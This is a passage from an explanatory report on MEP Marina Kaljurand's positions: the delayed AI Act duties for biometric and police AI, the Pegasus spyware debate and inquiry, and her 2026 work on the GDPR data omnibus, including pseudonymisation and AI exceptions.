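The National Law Review, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery. The Annex III uses include nearly all the biometric and police systems discussed here.

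The delay therefore affects retrospective facial recognition, live identification by private companies, and the forms of emotion recognition and biometric categorisation that remain legal. It also affects lie detectors, tools that estimate the risk of reoffending, and risk assessments of migrants. Passport gates that only verify a traveller's identity are not on the biometric list, so the delay does not affect them.

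The most important consequence for police is that, until December 2027, the AI Act does not require them to seek permission before searching recorded station footage for the robber. That duty, in Article 26(10), is among those postponed. National law may still require permission. EU data protection rules for police also apply in the meantime, and they allow officers to use biometric data to identify someone only where strictly necessary.

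Some systems may have even longer, because the 2024 law gave public authorities until August 2030 to make high-risk systems comply if those systems were already in use when the duties took effect.

Two of the postponed duties resemble amendments that Kaljurand signed in 2022. One is the fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27), although the final version no longer requires a six-week consultation. The other is the duty to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps to make a decision about them (Article 26(11)).

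LIBE and IMCO approved the omnibus on 2 June 2026 by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on 'digital omnibus' gets green light* (2026). The full Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Kaljurand's vote is unconfirmed in both cases. HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* shows that in the plenary vote 114 S&D members voted for it, 4 voted against, 11 abstained and 7 did not vote. Unlike the March 2024 figures, these do not rule out that she voted against.

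## Pegasus spyware and her 2026 work on data protection law

Kaljurand's statements on spyware and data protection are easier to find than those on facial recognition. She spoke in Parliament about Pegasus in September 2021, less than three weeks before a debate on police AI in which she did not speak. In 2026 she has been drafting Parliament's position on the data omnibus, the Commission's proposal to amend the GDPR and other data laws.

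### How Pegasus differs from facial recognition

Pegasus is spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments. The operator chooses a phone, and the software enters it through a security flaw, often without the owner touching anything. It can then read messages and switch on the camera and microphone. Etienne Maynier of Amnesty International's Security Lab told LIBE in November 2021 that Pegasus turned a phone into "an extremely invasive spying device" (Rogal, 2021, *European Parliament told Pegasus Project spyware routinely used against journalists*).

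A facial recognition camera scans everyone in view but reveals little about most of them, while Pegasus exposes nearly everything about one person and whatever friends and colleagues have sent to their phone. A judge can limit spyware to a single suspect, which is impossible with a live scan of a crowd. But spyware is harder to detect, because an infected phone looks normal. If a government hacks a journalist's phone without permission, nobody may know until an expert examines it.

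### Her speech of September 2021

In the summer of 2021, journalists revealed that governments had used Pegasus against reporters, activists and politicians. The European Parliament debated the affair on 15 September. Kaljurand said that advanced surveillance technology had once been limited to a few states but was now available to "any client of the unregulated global spyware industry". Her speech is in the Lithuanian edition of the debate's record, *Skandalas dėl šnipinėjimo programos „Pegasus“ (diskusijos)* (2021).

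She also said that NSO's spyware had targeted 50,000 people, which goes further than the evidence. The figure comes from a leaked list of phone numbers that NSO's clients had apparently selected. A number's presence on the list does not prove that anyone attacked the phone.

Kaljurand wanted Parliament to gather evidence and present conclusions. She said the technology could not be "rolled back", but that politicians could regulate the surveillance industry and set a global standard. She reminded members that David Kaye, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, had called in 2019 for a moratorium on transfers of spyware until international controls and a legal framework were in place. She did not explicitly endorse the moratorium, but presumably mentioned it because she favoured it.

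Others were more specific. Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian Green, demanded a moratorium on the sale, export and use of such technology, and Cornelia Ernst, a German member of the Left, wanted no member state to use it. Juan Ignacio Zoido Álvarez, a Spanish EPP member and former judge, disagreed, saying that police depended on surveillance tools to fight terrorism and drug trafficking, and that the problem was who used them. He wanted stricter controls on sales, so that only countries with good democratic credentials could buy them.

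Kaljurand's focus on the industry and on international rules resembles her earlier work on cyber security. Controls on sellers may keep spyware away from dictators, but they do less to stop an EU government that buys it lawfully from using it against its critics. Much of the debate was about the accusation that Hungary had done this. She did not say whether European police should be allowed to use spyware, or under what conditions.

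Two members connected Pegasus with the AI rules Parliament was then discussing. Vitanov said a similar debate about AI would soon follow, in which people would again use terrorism to justify surveillance. Bricmont called the scandal a frightening example of the risks of crime-fighting technology. Kaljurand did not mention AI, faces or biometric data. Parltrack lists no other speech by her up to 2024 in a debate with "spyware" in its title.

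Any link between her views on spyware and on biometric surveillance is therefore an inference. There is a limited similarity, because Kaye's moratorium, like the one in her amendment 185 of 2020, would have lasted until safeguards existed.

### Parliament's inquiry and the infection of one of its members

In March 2022 Parliament set up a committee of inquiry, known as PEGA, into Pegasus and similar spyware. The full Parliament adopted recommendations in June 2023, by 411 votes to 97, with 37 abstentions. They are not binding and do not include a complete ban.

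Members wanted governments to use spyware only in exceptional cases, for a defined purpose and a limited time. They said authorities should leave the data of lawyers, doctors, journalists and politicians alone unless there was evidence of a crime, and should tell people afterwards that they had been targeted. Parliament also asked for a European laboratory that could examine phones, and for a common definition of national security. The definition matters because governments often cite national security to justify surveillance, and the justice commissioner, Didier Reynders, acknowledged in the 2021 debate that EU data protection law may not apply to such surveillance.

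By the end of 2023, any member state that wanted to keep using spyware was to investigate alleged abuses, show that its laws met European standards, commit to involving the EU police agency Europol, and withdraw export licences that broke EU rules.

On 3 July 2026, the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, revealed that Pegasus had infected the phone of Stelios Kouloglou, a Greek journalist and former MEP who had been a substitute member of the inquiry committee. EDRi's *Joint Statement* (2026) dates the infections to around 21 October 2022 and to 6 and 7 March 2023, while the inquiry was under way.

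The Citizen Lab did not attribute the infections to any government. It found no indication that Greece was responsible or had ever been a Pegasus customer, although Greece has had a scandal over different spyware. The researchers suspected that at least one of the infections was the work of a customer that had previously hacked exiled Russian and Belarusian activists and journalists.

More than three and a half years passed between the first infection and its public discovery. Prior court approval is little help if an operator can ignore it unnoticed for that long, so the proposals to examine phones and notify targets look at least as important. Hannah Neumann, a German Green, urged other members to have their phones checked. She also criticised the Commission in *Pegasus Attack on the PEGA Committee* for failing to act on Parliament's proposals.

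Whether Kaljurand sat on the inquiry committee, how she voted on its recommendations and whether she responded to the Kouloglou finding are all unconfirmed.

### What the data omnibus would change

The Commission proposed the data omnibus on 19 November 2025. Stieffatre reported in *Major digital files this year have their rapporteurs in European Parliament* that Kaljurand is LIBE's rapporteur for it. LIBE shares responsibility with the industry committee, ITRE, whose rapporteur is Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the EPP. Kaljurand had experience of the subject, since Parltrack lists her speeches in debates on the GDPR, data transfers to the United States and the Data Act.

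The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) does not include the directive on police data in its opening list of laws, so the proposal would not directly change when police may use facial recognition. It mainly concerns companies and other public bodies.

The most disputed change is to the definition of personal data. Under the GDPR, information is personal if it relates to someone who can be identified, directly or indirectly. The Commission wanted whether information is personal to depend on who holds it. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces the name, would not be personal data for an organisation without the means to re-identify the person.

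A hospital might replace its patients' names with codes and send the records to a software company. The records remain personal data for the hospital because it keeps the key to the codes. If the company had no realistic way to identify the patients, the GDPR would not apply to its copy, so patients could not use their GDPR rights to see or delete it.

The change could also affect the AI Act, which uses the GDPR's definition of personal data and counts bodily data as biometric only if they meet that definition. A company that received coded measurements of how people walk could argue that it held no biometric data. The argument would be weaker for photographs of faces, because the company could often find the person's name online. Kaljurand is not known to have raised this point.

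A second change concerns biometric verification, such as the check at a passport gate. The GDPR generally forbids using biometric data to identify people without an exception such as explicit consent. The Commission proposed another exception for verification under the person's sole control. Under it, a bank's app could compare a customer's face with a template stored on the customer's own phone. A shop that compared every visitor with a list of shoplifters would not qualify, because it would be searching a database that it controlled.

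According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the EU's data protection regulators welcomed this exception but wanted the text to make clear that organisations should use less intrusive methods where reasonable. That addition seems sensible. With it, the exception poses little risk of mass surveillance, because nobody gains a collection of faces to search.

The remaining changes concern AI. Companies could rely on "legitimate interest" to train or operate AI systems with personal data. This legal basis lets an organisation use data without consent if it has a lawful purpose and needs the data, and if the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh its own. Many AI developers already rely on it, but the omnibus would write this practice into the law.

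Processing sensitive data, such as information on health, religion, political opinions or biometric features, requires an exception as well as a legal basis. The Commission proposed an exception for developing and operating AI. Developers would have to try to keep sensitive data out and remove any they found. If removal took disproportionate effort, they could leave the data in place but would have to prevent the system from using them in its output or disclosing them.

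### Her objections of January and March

Kaljurand challenged the AI exception at a LIBE hearing on 26 January 2026. She said it implied that AI systems processed data more safely than other methods and so needed fewer safeguards. She argued that the exception would end the GDPR's "technological neutrality".

Andrews, in *European Parliament LIBE hearing tackles Digital Omnibus skepticism*, describes the change Kaljurand challenged as one that would allow sensitive data to be used to detect and correct bias. Ermert, in *Digital "Omnibus*, describes it more broadly, as a privilege for AI companies to use such data. Ermert's description fits better with the reply Kaljurand received, which was about training AI models.

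Technological neutrality means the same rules apply whatever tool an organisation uses. An insurer that wanted to study customers' illnesses with ordinary statistics would need one of the existing exceptions, but if it built an AI model for the same purpose, it might be able to use the new exception. The AI model would be at least as risky for customers, since it can reproduce parts of its training data in ways its developers did not intend.

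Ana Gallego Torres, the Commission's director-general for justice and consumers, replied that the change only allowed for the possibility that personal information would be used to train a model. Developers would still have to meet the GDPR's requirements for legitimate interest, and developing AI was not a legitimate interest in itself.

Her reply shows that the exception would not be unlimited, but it does not answer Kaljurand's objection, because users of other technologies must also have a legal basis and would not get the exception. A better argument for the Commission is that a developer that collects billions of web pages will inevitably pick up posts in which people mention an illness or their religion, and may be unable to find them all. That could justify an exception for sensitive data that end up in a training set by accident. It is a weaker reason for the exception to cover the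 operation of AI systems, where a company has more control over the data it puts in.

In March, Kaljurand said that the planned changes to the definition of personal data would create more legal uncertainty, as Newman (2026) reported in *EU’s draft digital rules on personal data create uncertainty, lawmaker says*. Business groups, by contrast, had welcomed the new definition because they expected it to make it easier to ensure that data stayed anonymous.

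Both could be right. A company that receives coded records would have a clearer argument that the GDPR does not apply to it. But the same file could be personal data for one company and not for another, and its status could change when a company bought a second database or better software. Regulators would have to investigate whether each company could identify the people in the file before they knew whether they had any powers over it.

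The Commission also had some support from a September 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone who receives them. But Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, warned that the proposal "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

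Kaljurand also preferred a focused "fitness check", a review of how well existing law works, to sweeping changes in an omnibus, according to Digital Watch's *GDPR changes debated as EU seeks balance on data protection rules*. She had a good case, since the Commission had not carried out a full impact assessment. But companies that find the present rules unclear would have to wait for the review and then for a new proposal.

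### Her draft report

By June, Kaljurand had a LIBE draft that would have deleted several of the Commission's proposals to relax the GDPR and strengthened protection for electronic communications and devices and against online tracking, according to Tar's *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus* (2026). On 25 June, LIBE and ITRE published a joint draft report. It largely kept the earlier draft's safeguards on people's data rights and automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

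The LIBE draft is probably a better guide to Kaljurand's own preferences than the joint report, because the two committees negotiated the latter. The joint report still left some issues open, which EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026) attributes to disagreement between the political groups. How either draft treats biometric verification and sensitive data in AI is unconfirmed.

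On 1 July, Tar (2026) reported in *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker* that Kaljurand wanted the omnibus to leave the definition of personal data unchanged. She criticised national governments for failing to agree on the package and warned that further delay could weaken it. A few days earlier, a group of states led by Germany and Poland had blocked a compromise in the Council.

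The warning is slightly inconsistent with her preference in March for a review instead of an omnibus. She may have concluded that the package would go ahead anyway and that she could do more by improving it.

The committees discussed the draft on 13 July, and members tabled amendments after the summer. By October there were more than 1,000 on the GDPR and the related privacy rules, according to the *Ranking* (2026) by noyb, an Austrian privacy group. noyb graded each amendment by whether it would strengthen or weaken privacy. The *Data Privacy Ranking* on its GDPR-OMNIBUS website counts 248 amendments from EPP members that would weaken privacy and 24 that would strengthen it. For S&D members, the figures are 25 and 37.

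These grades are a campaign group's judgement, and the S&D total can't be used to assess Kaljurand's own amendments, if she tabled any. But the grades show how hard a compromise will be. On its site, noyb counts 43 amendments that would weaken privacy from Salla, her co-rapporteur, and 52 from Oliver Schenk, the EPP's shadow rapporteur in LIBE.

### The Council's position and the next steps

On 21 October 2026, the member states agreed on their negotiating position, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. The table compares that position with the Commission's proposal.

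| Subject | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of personal data | Depends on whether the holder can identify the person | Current definition kept, with new wording on pseudonymisation and on when a person is identifiable |
| Biometric verification | New exception where the person has sole control | Exception kept, with more safeguards |
| Sensitive data in AI | New exception for development and operation | Exception kept, with more safeguards |
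| Legitimate interest as a basis for AI | Written into the GDPR | Also written into the GDPR |

The Council agrees with Kaljurand on the definition. Member states had opposed the Commission's version since February, so this is probably not due to her influence. The new wording could still matter, because a narrow test of when a person is "identifiable" could have some of the same effect as a new definition. noyb also found that some EPP amendments would limit the scope of privacy protection, so the question remains open in Parliament.

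The Council has not accepted her objection on AI. It added safeguards to the exception for sensitive data, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). But AI developers would still have an exception that users of other technologies lack.

The Commission continues to defend the package. Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible for data protection, said in November that simplification "does not mean deregulation", as Duball (2026) reported in *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*. His statement fairly describes the exception for biometric verification on a person's own phone. It is less accurate for the originally proposed change to the definition of personal data, which would have removed some data from the GDPR.

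Talks between Parliament and the Council can begin only when Parliament has a position. In early October its camps still disagreed widely, according to Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026). Parliament is expected to decide in February 2027, according to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), which cites Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). The current GDPR continues to apply until the institutions agree on a final text.
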